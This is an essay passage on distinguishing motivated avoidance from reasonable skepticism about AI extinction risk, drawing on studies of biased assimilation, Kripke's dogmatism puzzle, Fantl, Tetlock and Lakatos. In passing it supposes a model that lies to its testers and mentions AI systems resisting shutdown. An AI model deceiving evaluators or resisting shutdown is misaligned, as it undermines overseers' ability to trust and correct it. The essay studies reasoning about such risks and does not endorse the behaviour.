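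But participants also preferred to hear from people who agreed with them about Coke and Pepsi or aisle and window seats. Hardly anyone would feel threatened by opposing views on these topics, so some of the preference for agreement must have little to do with dread. A skeptic who reads mostly other skeptics is showing a very common preference.

A survey before the 2015 Canadian election used undecided voters as a comparison to separate the wish to hear allies from the wish to avoid opponents. Supporters of the left-wing New Democrats were less interested than undecided voters in hearing from Conservatives. Conservatives were about as interested as undecided voters in hearing from New Democrats, and favored their own side only because they were more interested in hearing from it. This difference between left and right didn't hold up elsewhere. When Frimer and colleagues pooled their studies,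 liberals and conservatives preferred their own side about equally strongly.

None of these studies concerned AI, and none separated people who had weighed the opposing view from people who hadn't, so we can't get a likelihood ratio for avoidance from them. But they suggest that refusal is common enough among people with ordinary opinions that it would be surprising if only skeptics did it.

### Reasons a careful person has to refuse

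The most ordinary reason for refusing to engage is lack of time. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that a book on AI risk would change her mind, and that changing it, if she was wrong, would be worth 20 free hours to her. Reading the book is then worth a hundredth of that, or 12 minutes, so she should skip it, though she might well read a two-page summary. Human extinction would outweigh any number of free hours, but persuading the nurse would hardly affect whether it happens. The calculation comes out differently for a senator, or for an engineer building the AI systems in question.

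The philosopher Saul Kripke found a stranger argument for ignoring evidence, in a lecture of 1972. With *p* standing for something a woman knows, such as that her car is in the parking lot, it goes roughly like this:

1. She knows that *p*.
2. If *p* is true, any evidence against *p* is misleading, because it points to something false.
3. She can work this out, so she knows that any evidence against *p* is misleading.
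4. If she accepted such evidence, she would lose a true belief or gain a false one, and she wants above all to avoid that.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any evidence against *p* influence her.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion looks terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* applies this reasoning to the case of the car. It would have her ignore Doug, a reliable colleague, when he reports that he saw a car just like hers being towed away. Similar reasoning would have her ignore a call from the towing company, and then the empty space where she parked.

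Another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, answered that new evidence can change what a person knows. The woman knew where her car was before Doug spoke. After hearing his report, she may no longer know this, even if the car is still there. If she doesn't, she also no longer knows that his report is misleading, so she can't dismiss it on the basis of what she knew before.

This seems right about evidence that has already arrived. But Kripke pointed out that his puzzle was about a resolution made in advance. If the woman avoids Doug, she never receives the report that would undermine her knowledge, so Harman's answer doesn't apply to her. Someone who resolves to read nothing more about AI risk is in much the same position.

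The argument applies only to people who know that *p*, but people who merely think they know will feel equally entitled to use it. It also covers fewer skeptics than one might expect. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 2 percent doesn't claim to *know* that it won't happen, and so can't conclude that all evidence for it is misleading.

### Arguments one cannot answer

Many people have seen a trick proof that 1 equals 2. Most of them can't find the step that divides by zero, but they know there is a mistake somewhere, and nobody thinks them closed-minded for saying so. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a similar attitude toward arguments on controversial subjects. He holds that a person can know an argument is misleading even when every step seems compelling and they can't find the flaw.

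Fantl's view depends on what he means by an open mind. According to the review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks an open-minded person must, among other things, be willing to be significantly persuaded by an argument if they spend time on it, find its steps compelling and can't find a flaw. He thinks nobody should be willing to be persuaded this way by an argument they know is misleading.

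He adds that a lack of expertise can help someone know that an argument misleads. Some invented numbers show how that could work. Suppose an expert would find the flaw in 90 of every 100 flawed arguments, an amateur would find it in only 10, and neither would ever see a flaw in a sound argument. Both give an argument a 5 percent chance of being sound, study it, and find nothing wrong. The expert would nearly always have found a flaw if there were one, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and she should raise her estimate to about 34 percent. The amateur's likelihood ratio is only 1.1, which raises his estimate to 5.5 percent, so he is right to be almost unmoved by the argument even though he can't answer it.

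Scott Alexander, the blogger who replied to Pinker about AI, describes being the amateur in an essay called *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. (In psychology, an animal shows learned helplessness when it has been unable to escape electric shocks and stops trying, even once it could escape.) Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who argued that historians had the chronology of the ancient world badly wrong, then the rebuttals, then Velikovsky's replies, and found each convincing in turn. He decided that in a field where anyone could persuade him of anything, finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true, and that he should stay with the experts.

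This is a respectable reason to be unmoved by a clever argument for human extinction. A reader who can't tell a good argument about future machines from a bad one gains little by reading ten more. But the reader can only defer to the experts if they agree, and on AI they don't. Averaging their estimates wouldn't bring the reader to zero either, since the median answer in the survey Noah Smith cites was well above it. Similarly, the amateur in the example was entitled to keep his initial 5 percent, but the argument's failure to persuade him gives him no reason to go lower.

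Fantl's permission to refuse is harder to claim for AI risk arguments than for the trick proof. Everyone knows that 1 doesn't equal 2, but the claim that AI could kill everyone isn't plainly false, so a skeptic would need some independent reason to know it's false.

### Refusing to debate in public

A person may read the arguments and still refuse to debate them. A public debate presents two positions as equals, and a biologist may decline to share a stage with a creationist for that reason alone. Pinker has turned down a public debate on AI risk but still argues about it in print.

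Fantl's further reason for not engaging is that it can be manipulative when someone has no intention of changing her mind, because she may seem open to persuasion when she isn't. He also thinks it may not work. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, disagrees and argues that such engagement can be fruitful. A skeptic could act on either view without being afraid of anything.

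How skeptics are received can also affect whether they engage. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on the threat of very advanced AI to attending a service of someone else's faith. He describes the people there as friendly and well-meaning, and rejects the idea that they are frauds. But they made him feel that his doubts showed a lack of imagination, knowledge or even empathy, and he noticed other people apologizing before they raised a doubt. This is one person's account, and he has a position to defend. Still, a skeptic who has been to one such conference and declines the next may be avoiding the people there rather than the arguments.

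### Who bothers to write the criticism

People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have an obvious reason to study the question, publish on it and prepare answers to objections, while people who think it very unlikely have almost no reason to do so. They may read an article or two, find it unconvincing and return to other concerns, such as malaria or their mortgage. Most of those who do write criticism need some other motive, commonly anger, political rivalry or the fun of mocking a strange idea.

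Suppose 1,000 people have looked at AI risk arguments and rejected them. A hundred of them strongly dislike the people who make the arguments, and 15 of those write an article about the arguments. The other 900 have no strong feelings, and only 5 of them write anything. A reader who collects all 20 articles will find that three-quarters come from hostile critics, although only a tenth of the people who rejected the arguments are hostile. If hostile critics are also careless, the reader may conclude that nobody has a serious answer, but he would have found the same thing whether or not one existed.

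It would be just as wrong to infer that the critics must be right and only lack the time to prove it. Motives can also change. Opponents of climate science worked hard on their case once regulation threatened their income, and AI companies that face costly rules have the same incentive to pay for polished criticism. Lack of incentive also explains some people's failure to engage better than others'. A novelist who finds the danger implausible has little reason to study it, but an engineer who spends every day making AI systems more capable has good reason to.

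### What AI experts know of the arguments

Many AI experts don't seem to have studied the arguments about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About a tenth (111) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program that supported the survey.

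Asked about instrumental convergence, the third step of the argument for extinction risk, 63 percent had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it. Among academics the figure was 70 percent. Just 21 percent of all respondents knew at least a fair amount about it. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term at all, which doesn't match the survey's own results.)

Respondents who knew the term better were less inclined to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was modest (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Of those who knew the term well, 29 percent thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

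Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, explaining the argument would be enough to persuade skeptics. But the correlation between familiarity and concern would look the same if concern led to familiarity. People who start to worry about AI read about it and learn the terms, while people who find the idea silly don't, and the previous section's engineer with stock options might not either. A person's job could also explain both their familiarity and their concern. AI safety researchers know the terms because they work with them, and many chose the work because they were already worried. The sample included only about ten of them, but they disagreed so strongly with the statement that people overstate the risks that they could account for a good part of a correlation this small.

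People can also recognize an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents couldn't say much about instrumental convergence, but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

Field also ran a small experiment that bears on whether ignorance causes skepticism or the reverse. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to show that any passage had an effect. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, one might have expected a larger change. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and five minutes is too little time to learn a field. Field says that people may have been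 defensive, but they may also have sensibly decided that a short excerpt from a long dispute shouldn't change their views much.

The survey is most useful as a warning about whom to count. If most AI experts outside the safety field had never met the argument, an observer who took their silence for avoidance would usually be wrong. (The events of 2026 have probably made the argument more familiar since.)

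### Telling one refusal from another

Careful people often refuse to engage with arguments too, so a refusal alone is only weak evidence of motivated avoidance, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. It is more informative when the observer knows what else the person reads, what they lose by refusing and how well they already understand the argument.

Suppose a man says he won't read about AI and extinction because speculation about the future is a waste of time. That reason explains his behavior if he also ignores forecasts about fusion power and Mars colonies. It doesn't if he spends his evenings reading essays about how AI will cure aging by 2040, since those are at least as speculative, and the most obvious difference is that they're pleasant. The comparison has to be with something equally speculative but more welcome. Finding that he prefers authors who agree with him proves little,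 because people do the same even on trivial subjects such as soft drinks.

If someone's reason for refusing is sincere, they should be willing to engage when it no longer applies. Someone who has no time for a book should be willing to read two pages, and someone who won't debate the argument because that would lend it standing should be willing to read it privately. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for an ideal reasoner, evidence that takes no time or effort to get is never expected to make decisions worse, so someone who turns down evidence that takes almost none must have some other reason. They might be afraid or bored, or they may have decided, with Fantl, that the argument can't be right. Most of the participants in the marriage experiment also refused a short online reading task, and few of them can have done so out of terror. Refusing a short, private reading is therefore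 better evidence of avoidance than refusing a debate, but it isn't close to proof.

An observer usually can't see what someone reads in private, so people are much better placed to apply this test to themselves than to others. Someone who notices that he has opened the same two-page summary four times and closed it each time has a reason to suspect avoidance that his critics usually lack.

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which an outsider can run. A person tries to pass for someone who holds the opposite view, much as a machine in Turing's original test tries to pass for a human in conversation. A skeptic would write the case for AI risk as persuasively as she could, and the organizers would mix her statement with others by people who believe it. If judges who are themselves concerned about AI can't pick hers out, she understands the argument as its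 believers do.

A skeptic who passes has already considered the strongest form of the argument, so if she declines to hear it again, she is probably not trying to avoid it, though she might still be using some other way to keep it from persuading her. Failing is much weaker evidence, since Field's figures suggest that many AI experts would fail simply because they had never come across instrumental convergence. The judges may also trust a statement that uses their own jargon and suspect one that puts the same idea in plain words.

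How a person responds to correction is better evidence than the original mistake. Suppose a skeptic writes that people worried about AI expect machines to develop a lust for power. A friend tells her that they don't, and explains instrumental convergence. If she replies that this argument is wrong too and says why, she is engaging with it. If she instead agrees that she had misunderstood, but repeats her original claim a month later, she has gone back to the version that was easier to dismiss. She could have forgotten the conversation, but forgetting becomes a poor explanation if this happens three times.

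## Judging unwelcome evidence more harshly

Someone who reads AI risk arguments can still avoid their conclusion by holding them to a stricter standard than reassuring ones. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the two standards as questions people ask themselves. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like, and the answer is nearly always yes, because there is some evidence for almost anything. They ask "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike, and the answer is rarely yes, because almost every study has a flaw. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan later tested this idea in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*.

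Suppose an executive at an AI company gets two reports on its new model. In the first, the model behaved well in all forty trials. He reads the summary and forwards it to his board. In the second, the model lied to its testers in some of its forty trials. He reads that report to the last page and decides that forty trials aren't many and that the testers gave the model very strange instructions. Both objections are true, but they also apply to the first report, which he didn't check for faults.

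Dawson and colleagues used a puzzle to show that looking for faults can make people reason *better*. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Only about one person in five gives the right answer, E and 7. People often choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, while a vowel behind the 7 would.

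Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell students a version about death. A questionnaire first classed the students as high or low in "emotional lability" (how strong and changeable their emotions were). They then chose two cards to test a rule about a group of monks and rabbis. For some students the rule was that everyone with high lability had died early, and for others that everyone with low lability had. Of the 24 students whose own type was in the rule, and who therefore had reason to fear an early death if it was true, 11 chose the right cards. Of the other 20, 2 did. The sample was small, but a second experiment, with an insulting stereotype in place of early death, gave a similar result.

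Someone who dreads the thought of AI catastrophe may be good at finding flaws in the case that AI is dangerous, and other people should take those flaws seriously. But the same person is more likely to miss flaws in the case that AI is safe.

### The classic experiments

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments in which students tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The deficiency didn't exist, and the test strip never changed color. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The students with the bad result took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more things in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

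The retesting could come from asking "Must I believe this?", but it could also come from surprise. A student who feels perfectly well has good reason to be surprised by the news that something is wrong with her, and most people would recheck a surprising result.

For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Every student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. One study compared neighboring states, and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so each method supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others.

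The students rated how well the researchers had carried out each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found much the same pattern.

| Average rating of the study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found that executions deter murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Found that they don't | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

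Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation. Lord and colleagues also asked the students how their opinions had changed. After reading only a card with a study's result, both groups said they had moved a little toward that result. But after reading the study's details and criticisms of it, supporters of the death penalty said the study against deterrence had made them slightly more supportive, and opponents said the study in favor had made them more opposed. Overall, each side reported ending up further from the other, an effect known as attitude polarization.

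The original experiment had no comparison group, so Guess and Coppock think it didn't show polarization. They randomly gave other participants different amounts of evidence for each side, and those people's opinions moved in the direction of the evidence whichever side they had started on. They add that earlier repeats of the experiment found no polarization when researchers measured opinions before and after, rather than asking people how much their opinions had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently. People can apparently rate an unwelcome study poorly and still be slightly persuaded by it.

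For *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) wanted arguments that people felt strongly about, so they took some on gun control and affirmative action from real campaign groups and edited them to be similar in length and difficulty. In two experiments, 262 students at Stony Brook University each rated eight arguments on one of these issues, four from each side. The instructions repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside. Students with strong opinions, and those who knew most about politics, still rated their own side's arguments as stronger. The effect was usually weaker, and sometimes absent, among students with weak opinions or little knowledge.

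A computer timed the students without their knowledge. The best-informed and most opinionated ones spent four to seven seconds (25–50%) longer on arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, the students also listed their thoughts. They had more thoughts about opposing arguments than about ones they agreed with, and nearly all of their thoughts about opposing arguments were criticisms.

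Taber and Lodge did find polarization when they asked students the same six questions before and after the students rated the arguments. Those who rated the arguments most unevenly ended up with more extreme opinions, while the more even-handed students didn't. This is better evidence than the 1979 self-reports, but the researchers didn't assign students to rate unevenly, so the uneven ratings may not have caused the polarization. A student whose opinion was already hardening for another reason might also have rated the other side's arguments lower.

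A person who knows a lot about gun control has many objections ready, and she'd need a few extra seconds to go through them whether or not she wanted the argument to fail. The result about knowledge therefore doesn't establish that informed people are no fairer than others. Similarly, an AI researcher who responds to the argument for extinction risk with ten objections in a row would have them ready whether or not he wanted the argument to fail.

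Uneven scrutiny is also common across the political spectrum. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found partisan bias in both liberals and conservatives.

### Doubt without a motive

People also trust a source less when it says something improbable, even if they don't care whether it's true. Suppose a man tells two neighbors, Ruth and Helen, that he has just seen a parrot in the park. Neither cares whether there is one. Both think there is an 80 percent chance that he has good eyesight, in which case he is right about such things 90 percent of the time. Otherwise he is guessing and is right half the time. Before he spoke, Ruth put the chance of a parrot in the park at 1 percent. Helen had seen a poster about an escaped parrot and put it at 50 percent.

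In 10,000 occasions like this one, Ruth would expect the man to have good eyesight on 8,000, with a parrot present on 80 of those. He reports a parrot on 72 of the 80, and mistakenly on 792 of the other 7,920. On the remaining 2,000 occasions he is guessing, and he reports a parrot 1,000 times and is right 10 times. Of the 1,864 reports in total, he has good eyesight in 864, or 46 percent, and there is a parrot in 82, or 4.4 percent.

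In general, if *r* is the listener's trust in the source before the report and *h* is her belief in the claim, Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{report})=\frac{r\,[0.9h+0.1(1-h)]}{r\,[0.9h+0.1(1-h)]+0.5(1-r)}$$

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})=\frac{h\,[0.9r+0.5(1-r)]}{r\,[0.9h+0.1(1-h)]+0.5(1-r)}$$

The table shows the results for Ruth, Helen, and a third neighbor who was already almost certain about the parrot. All three began with 80 percent trust in the man.

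| Belief in the parrot before | Trust in the man after | Belief in the parrot after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 82% |
| 99% | 88% | 99.8% |

The first column of results looks like biased assimilation. Those who doubted the claim think less of the man, and those who believed it think more of him, though nobody wanted the claim to be true or false. So when a skeptic hears someone predict human extinction and concludes that the person has poor judgment, that alone is very little evidence that the skeptic is motivated, because someone who had reasoned carefully and gave the prediction a 1 percent chance should conclude something similar.

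But Ruth also moved toward the claim. Her odds on the parrot rose by a factor of about 4.6, as Helen's did. If three more neighbors with the same record each reported a parrot independently, she should end up at 81 percent. Someone who stays at 1 percent by finding a new reason to discount each neighbor, or who becomes *more* certain that there is no parrot, is behaving differently from Ruth. Failing to move toward the claim, or moving away from it, is therefore stronger evidence of motivated avoidance than a low opinion of the source.

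They still aren't proof. Perhaps the man reports a parrot every morning, so his report isn't evidence of one, or perhaps the other three neighbors all heard it from him. It can even make sense to believe a claim less after hearing someone make it. A buyer may grow more suspicious when a car dealer volunteers that the car has never been in a crash. And if a famous expert on AI risk, who has had years to prepare, offers only a feeble argument for it, a listener may reasonably conclude that there isn't a better one and worry less.

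Small changes in a probability estimate are also hard to see. Ruth would say "Don't be silly" at 1 percent, and probably at 4.4 percent too.

### What the climate research left open

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found the same ambiguity in research on why many Americans reject climate science. These people may judge the evidence to fit a conclusion they want to reach, or they may want to be right but trust different sources.

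In an experiment Druckman helped run, a statement that scientists agree on human-caused warming raised belief in it among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. They may have been defending their opinion, or they may already have had little confidence in climate scientists. Another researcher showed Republicans one of eight messages calling for government action on climate change. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. The drop in support seems harder to explain without a motive, although a listener can sensibly do the opposite of what a speaker recommends if she thinks he is well informed and is addressing people whose interests conflict with hers.

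Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the climate evidence fits both explanations, and that there is little clear evidence that motivated reasoning is either common or rare. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to change a skeptic's mind, because a person who distrusts the source may listen to a different one, while a person who is protecting a conclusion will probably find fault with that one too. Suppose a skeptic rejects a report on dangerous AI behavior because its authors work for a company that profits from hype. Her friend could show her the same finding from a critic of the industry whom she admires. If she then decides that the critic's judgment can't be trusted either, the company was probably not her real objection.

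The problem is worse than they suggest, because someone who is only trying to be accurate can still let what she already believes about a question affect how she judges the evidence. Ruth was only trying to be accurate when her belief about parrots lowered her trust in the man who reported one. They hold that such a person would judge the evidence independently of that belief, so they treat its influence as a sign of wanting a particular answer.

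The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended uneven scrutiny on other grounds in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). Nobody can examine everything closely, so people look hardest at results that don't fit what they believe, much as a physicist would with a reading that contradicts a well-tested theory. The harder they look, the more likely they are to find a flaw or another explanation for the result. If they find one, they are right to give the result less weight.

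Each of these steps is reasonable, but together they can leave someone with lopsided evidence. Suppose two students who know nothing about AI read the same two reports, one alarming and one reassuring, each with a hidden flaw. Anna reads the alarming report first and believes it. The reassuring one then puzzles her, so she studies it closely and finds its flaw. Ben reads them in the opposite order and finds the flaw in the alarming one. Both now know of one flawed report and one that seems sound, and both have drawn a fair conclusion from what they know. They disagree only because they read the reports in a different order. But once Anna realizes that she never looked for a flaw in the alarming report, she should trust it less or go back and check it.

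### What remains unknown

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reviewed the field in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. They have no doubt that motivated reasoning exists, but they found that psychologists still can't say with much confidence what sets it off, how it works, or whether it is responsible for a particular biased judgment.

A coffee drinker who finds fault with a study linking coffee to poor health may be protecting a pleasure or her idea of herself as a coffee drinker. Similarly, an AI engineer who finds fault with a study of AI risk could be protecting his salary or his belief that he does good work, so an observer who is sure the motive is salary is guessing.

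People may just think longer about evidence they dislike, or they may also apply different standards to it. In one example from the review, people can compare a politician they dislike with how politicians *ought* to behave, and one they like with how other politicians *do* behave. Someone could treat claims about AI the same way, by expecting warnings to be as certain as physics but reassurances to be only as certain as an ordinary business forecast.

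The third question is the one that Druckman and McGrath raised. What people want to be true is usually also what they already believe, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. One recent experiment measured wishes and beliefs separately and found that both affected how people judged a study, though either may have helped to produce the other. (Experiments that change people's motives while keeping the evidence the same offer a cleaner comparison.)

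Hutmacher and colleagues also describe a disagreement that no experiment can settle. On one view, a person who has formed her opinions carefully can expect the arguments against them to contain more flaws, so she is entitled to judge those arguments more harshly. On another, a study's quality doesn't depend on whether the reader likes the result, so she should hold it to the same standard either way. Researchers often don't know what an unbiased answer would look like, because there is no correct number of flaws to find in an argument.

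According to the review, motivated reasoning seems especially common when the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence about machines that nobody has built yet is highly ambiguous, so wishes can easily influence how people on both sides interpret it, but people can also disagree about it honestly.

### Proof of danger and proof of safety

The usual complaint about uneven scrutiny in AI disputes is that skeptics demand empirical proof of danger but never of safety. A skeptic might dismiss the argument for extinction risk as speculation, then say that engineers will fix any problems as they come up, which is also a prediction about machines that don't exist yet.

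A skeptic could reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the alarming claim, as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal court. Drug regulators do the reverse and make the company show that its drug is safe before selling it. Many people who worry about AI want governments to treat it like a new drug, while many skeptics want them to treat it like most other inventions, which people may sell until someone shows that they do harm. Since people haven't agreed on which rule suits AI, a demand for proof of danger is weak evidence of avoidance. Someone who dismissed the risk after careful thought would make the same demand if she favored the rule for most inventions.

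Rules like these are mainly for deciding what to do under uncertainty, and they depend on how bad each mistake would be. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. If it costs $50 billion, the chance has to be above 50 percent. So two people who both put the chance at 10 percent will disagree about whether there is enough evidence to act if one thinks the precaution costs $1 billion and the other thinks it costs $50 billion.

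But a rule about who must prove what doesn't show what is likely. A jury that acquits a man hasn't found that he is innocent. The skeptic applies a double standard if she goes from "nobody has proved that AI is dangerous" to "AI is safe", and would laugh at someone who went from "nobody has proved that AI is safe" to "AI is dangerous". (People who are concerned about AI can make the same mistake the other way round.)

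Theproof she has in mind also matters. If only an actual extinction would convince her, no evidence could change her mind before it was too late. If she says she'd take the risk seriously once AI systems resisted shutdown in ordinary use, evidence could meet her standard.

### The reversal test

A simple way to look for a double standard is to imagine that a study had come out the other way and ask whether you would still accept its method. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and told some students to ask themselves this question as they read. These students judged the two studies more evenly. The instruction worked better than telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which may help explain why Taber and Lodge's repeated appeals to fairness had so little effect.

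We can directly compare how the executive reacted to the two reports. He forwarded a report with forty trials in which the model behaved well, then objected to forty trials when the model lied.

The executive might answer that the two results don't deserve equal weight, and in general he'd be right. Suppose a dangerous model has a 60 percent chance of lying at least once in forty trials, and a safe one has a 5 percent chance. Seeing a lie then gives a likelihood ratio of 12 in favor of danger. Seeing none gives a ratio of only about 2.4 in favor of safety, because dangerous models would often pass the test too. He should therefore take the *bad* report more seriously than the good one.

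His other objection, that the testers gave the model strange instructions, is better. Such instructions might make half of all safe models lie. If so, the ratio for a lie falls from 12 to 1.2, and the bad report is almost no evidence against the model. But the ratio for a clean result also falls, from 2.4 to 1.25, so if he uses this objection, he has to give his good news much less weight too.

Honest people can fail some versions of the reversal test. If the man in the park had said there was no parrot, Ruth's trust in him would have risen to 88 percent instead of falling to 46. A change in how much someone trusts a source is therefore weak evidence of motive. A complaint about method is more useful, because the sample is forty trials whatever the model did in them. Even then, the executive may just have overlooked the same fault in the welcome report, as Anna did.

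So it is most informative to point out the fault to him. If he agrees and tells his board not to rely on the first report either, he was probably reading carelessly. If he says that forty trials are enough when the results are favorable, that is much stronger evidence of a motive, though he may only be embarrassed about having sent the report to the board.

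## Changing objections

Suppose a retired teacher tells her nephew that AI can't be dangerous because chatbots can't do arithmetic. He opens one on his phone, and it correctly answers the few sums she gives it. She accepts this but says a computer doesn't want anything, so it would have no reason to hurt anyone. He explains that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. She thinks about this and says that somebody would notice in time, and she remains as relaxed as she was at the start.

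The nephew may conclude that she had already made up her mind and was looking for reasons to support it. If she was calm because chatbots couldn't do arithmetic, watching one do arithmetic should have made her less calm. It didn't, so her calm must depend on something else. That could be a wish not to think about the end of the world, or it could be the two objections she hadn't mentioned yet, since people usually stop giving reasons when they think they've given enough.

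People worried about AI risk face the same suspicion when they revise their predicted dates or their account of the threat. For example, The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* accuses two leading pessimists of retreating from predicting malign machines to claiming that intentions are irrelevant.

### Explaining a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts say when events prove them wrong. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts, beginning in the 1980s, and later asked many of them to explain what had happened. He called their explanations belief-system defenses, because they let an expert admit that a forecast had failed and keep the beliefs behind it. Three of them are easy to recognize in arguments about AI:

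- Almost right: the event nearly happened. Experts who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point out that it voted to stay in 1995 by only about one percentage point.
- Right but early: the event is still coming. A skeptic who wrote in 2023 that language models had reached their limit may now say that the limit is a little further on.
- Conditions were not met: the forecast was that one thing would follow if another happened, and the other never did. An economist who promised that free markets would make a country rich may say that its government never really freed them.

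Experts used these defenses mainly after their forecasts had failed. Any of the explanations might be true, and Canada did come close to breaking up. But the same close vote meant that experts who had predicted Canada would hold together were nearly wrong, and Tetlock found that successful forecasters seldom said this about their own predictions. So the closeness of an event can't be the only reason people bring it up.

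Some of this may be innocent, because almost anyone looks for a cause when a forecast fails but has nothing to explain when it comes true. Tetlock's experts were also talking about politics rather than AI, and he couldn't observe their motives, just as the nephew can't observe his aunt's. A single "almost right" is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning. The evidence is stronger if someone says it after every failure and never says "almost wrong" after a success.

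### Neptune and Vulcan

Changing part of a view to save the rest can also be good science. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He worked out where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

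Mercury was off course too, so Le Verrier tried the same idea again and proposed a planet close to the Sun, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success. Some supposed instead that dust, or bodies too small to see, were disturbing Mercury. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's path with a new theory of gravity that needed no extra planet or dust.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists may reasonably protect a theory from its early failures, but that their revisions should be judged by what they predict. He called a series of revisions progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if it only explains away each failure after it happens. The discovery of Neptune is the model of a progressive revision. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's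 orbit, and found it in a part of the sky they had no other reason to search.

The teacher could revise her view in either way. She might say that the chatbot has memorized common sums and will fail at long ones that nobody has written down. Her nephew can test that in a minute, and if she's right, he learns something about chatbots. Or she might say that arithmetic was never real intelligence. That may be true, but nothing the chatbot does could be evidence against it.

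Lakatos's distinction is a way to judge a series of revisions, but it doesn't reveal anyone's motives. When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, he was repeating a method that had worked brilliantly once, not avoiding an unwelcome truth. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend complained that Lakatos set no deadline, so anyone allowed to wait for a failing theory to recover can always wait a little longer. A skeptic who has made three bad forecasts about AI can't use Lakatos's distinction to decide whether to give up her theory now or after a fourth.

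### Several objections from the start

The teacher may have had all three objections in mind before her nephew arrived. Suppose she thinks that a catastrophe would have to get past three obstacles. AI would have to surpass people at nearly everything, it would have to pursue aims that conflict with theirs, and people would have to fail to stop it. She gives each obstacle a 20 percent chance of falling, granted that the ones before it have fallen. Her probability of catastrophe is then:

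$$0.2\times0.2\times0.2=0.008$$

Her starting probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose she becomes convinced that AI will surpass people at nearly everything. Two obstacles remain, so her probability should rise to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. She can still consistently say that catastrophe is very unlikely, but she can't consistently stay at 0.8 percent. She would have to cut the chance of overcoming each remaining obstacle from 20 percent to about 9 percent, and learning that AI is more capable than she thought gives her no reason to do that.

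She will probably tell her nephew "I still don't believe it" at both 0.8 percent and 4 percent. He may think her view hasn't changed, even though her estimate is five times as high. If a second obstacle falls, she should be at 20 percent, and he would then have reason to expect her to sound different.

In practice, new evidence seldom removes an obstacle completely. If better chatbots only persuade her that the first obstacle has a 60 percent chance of being overcome, her total should rise to 2.4 percent. It should rise further if the chatbots also give her reason to doubt the other obstacles. Someone who badly misjudged how capable AI would become has some reason to wonder whether she has also misjudged how easily people could control it.

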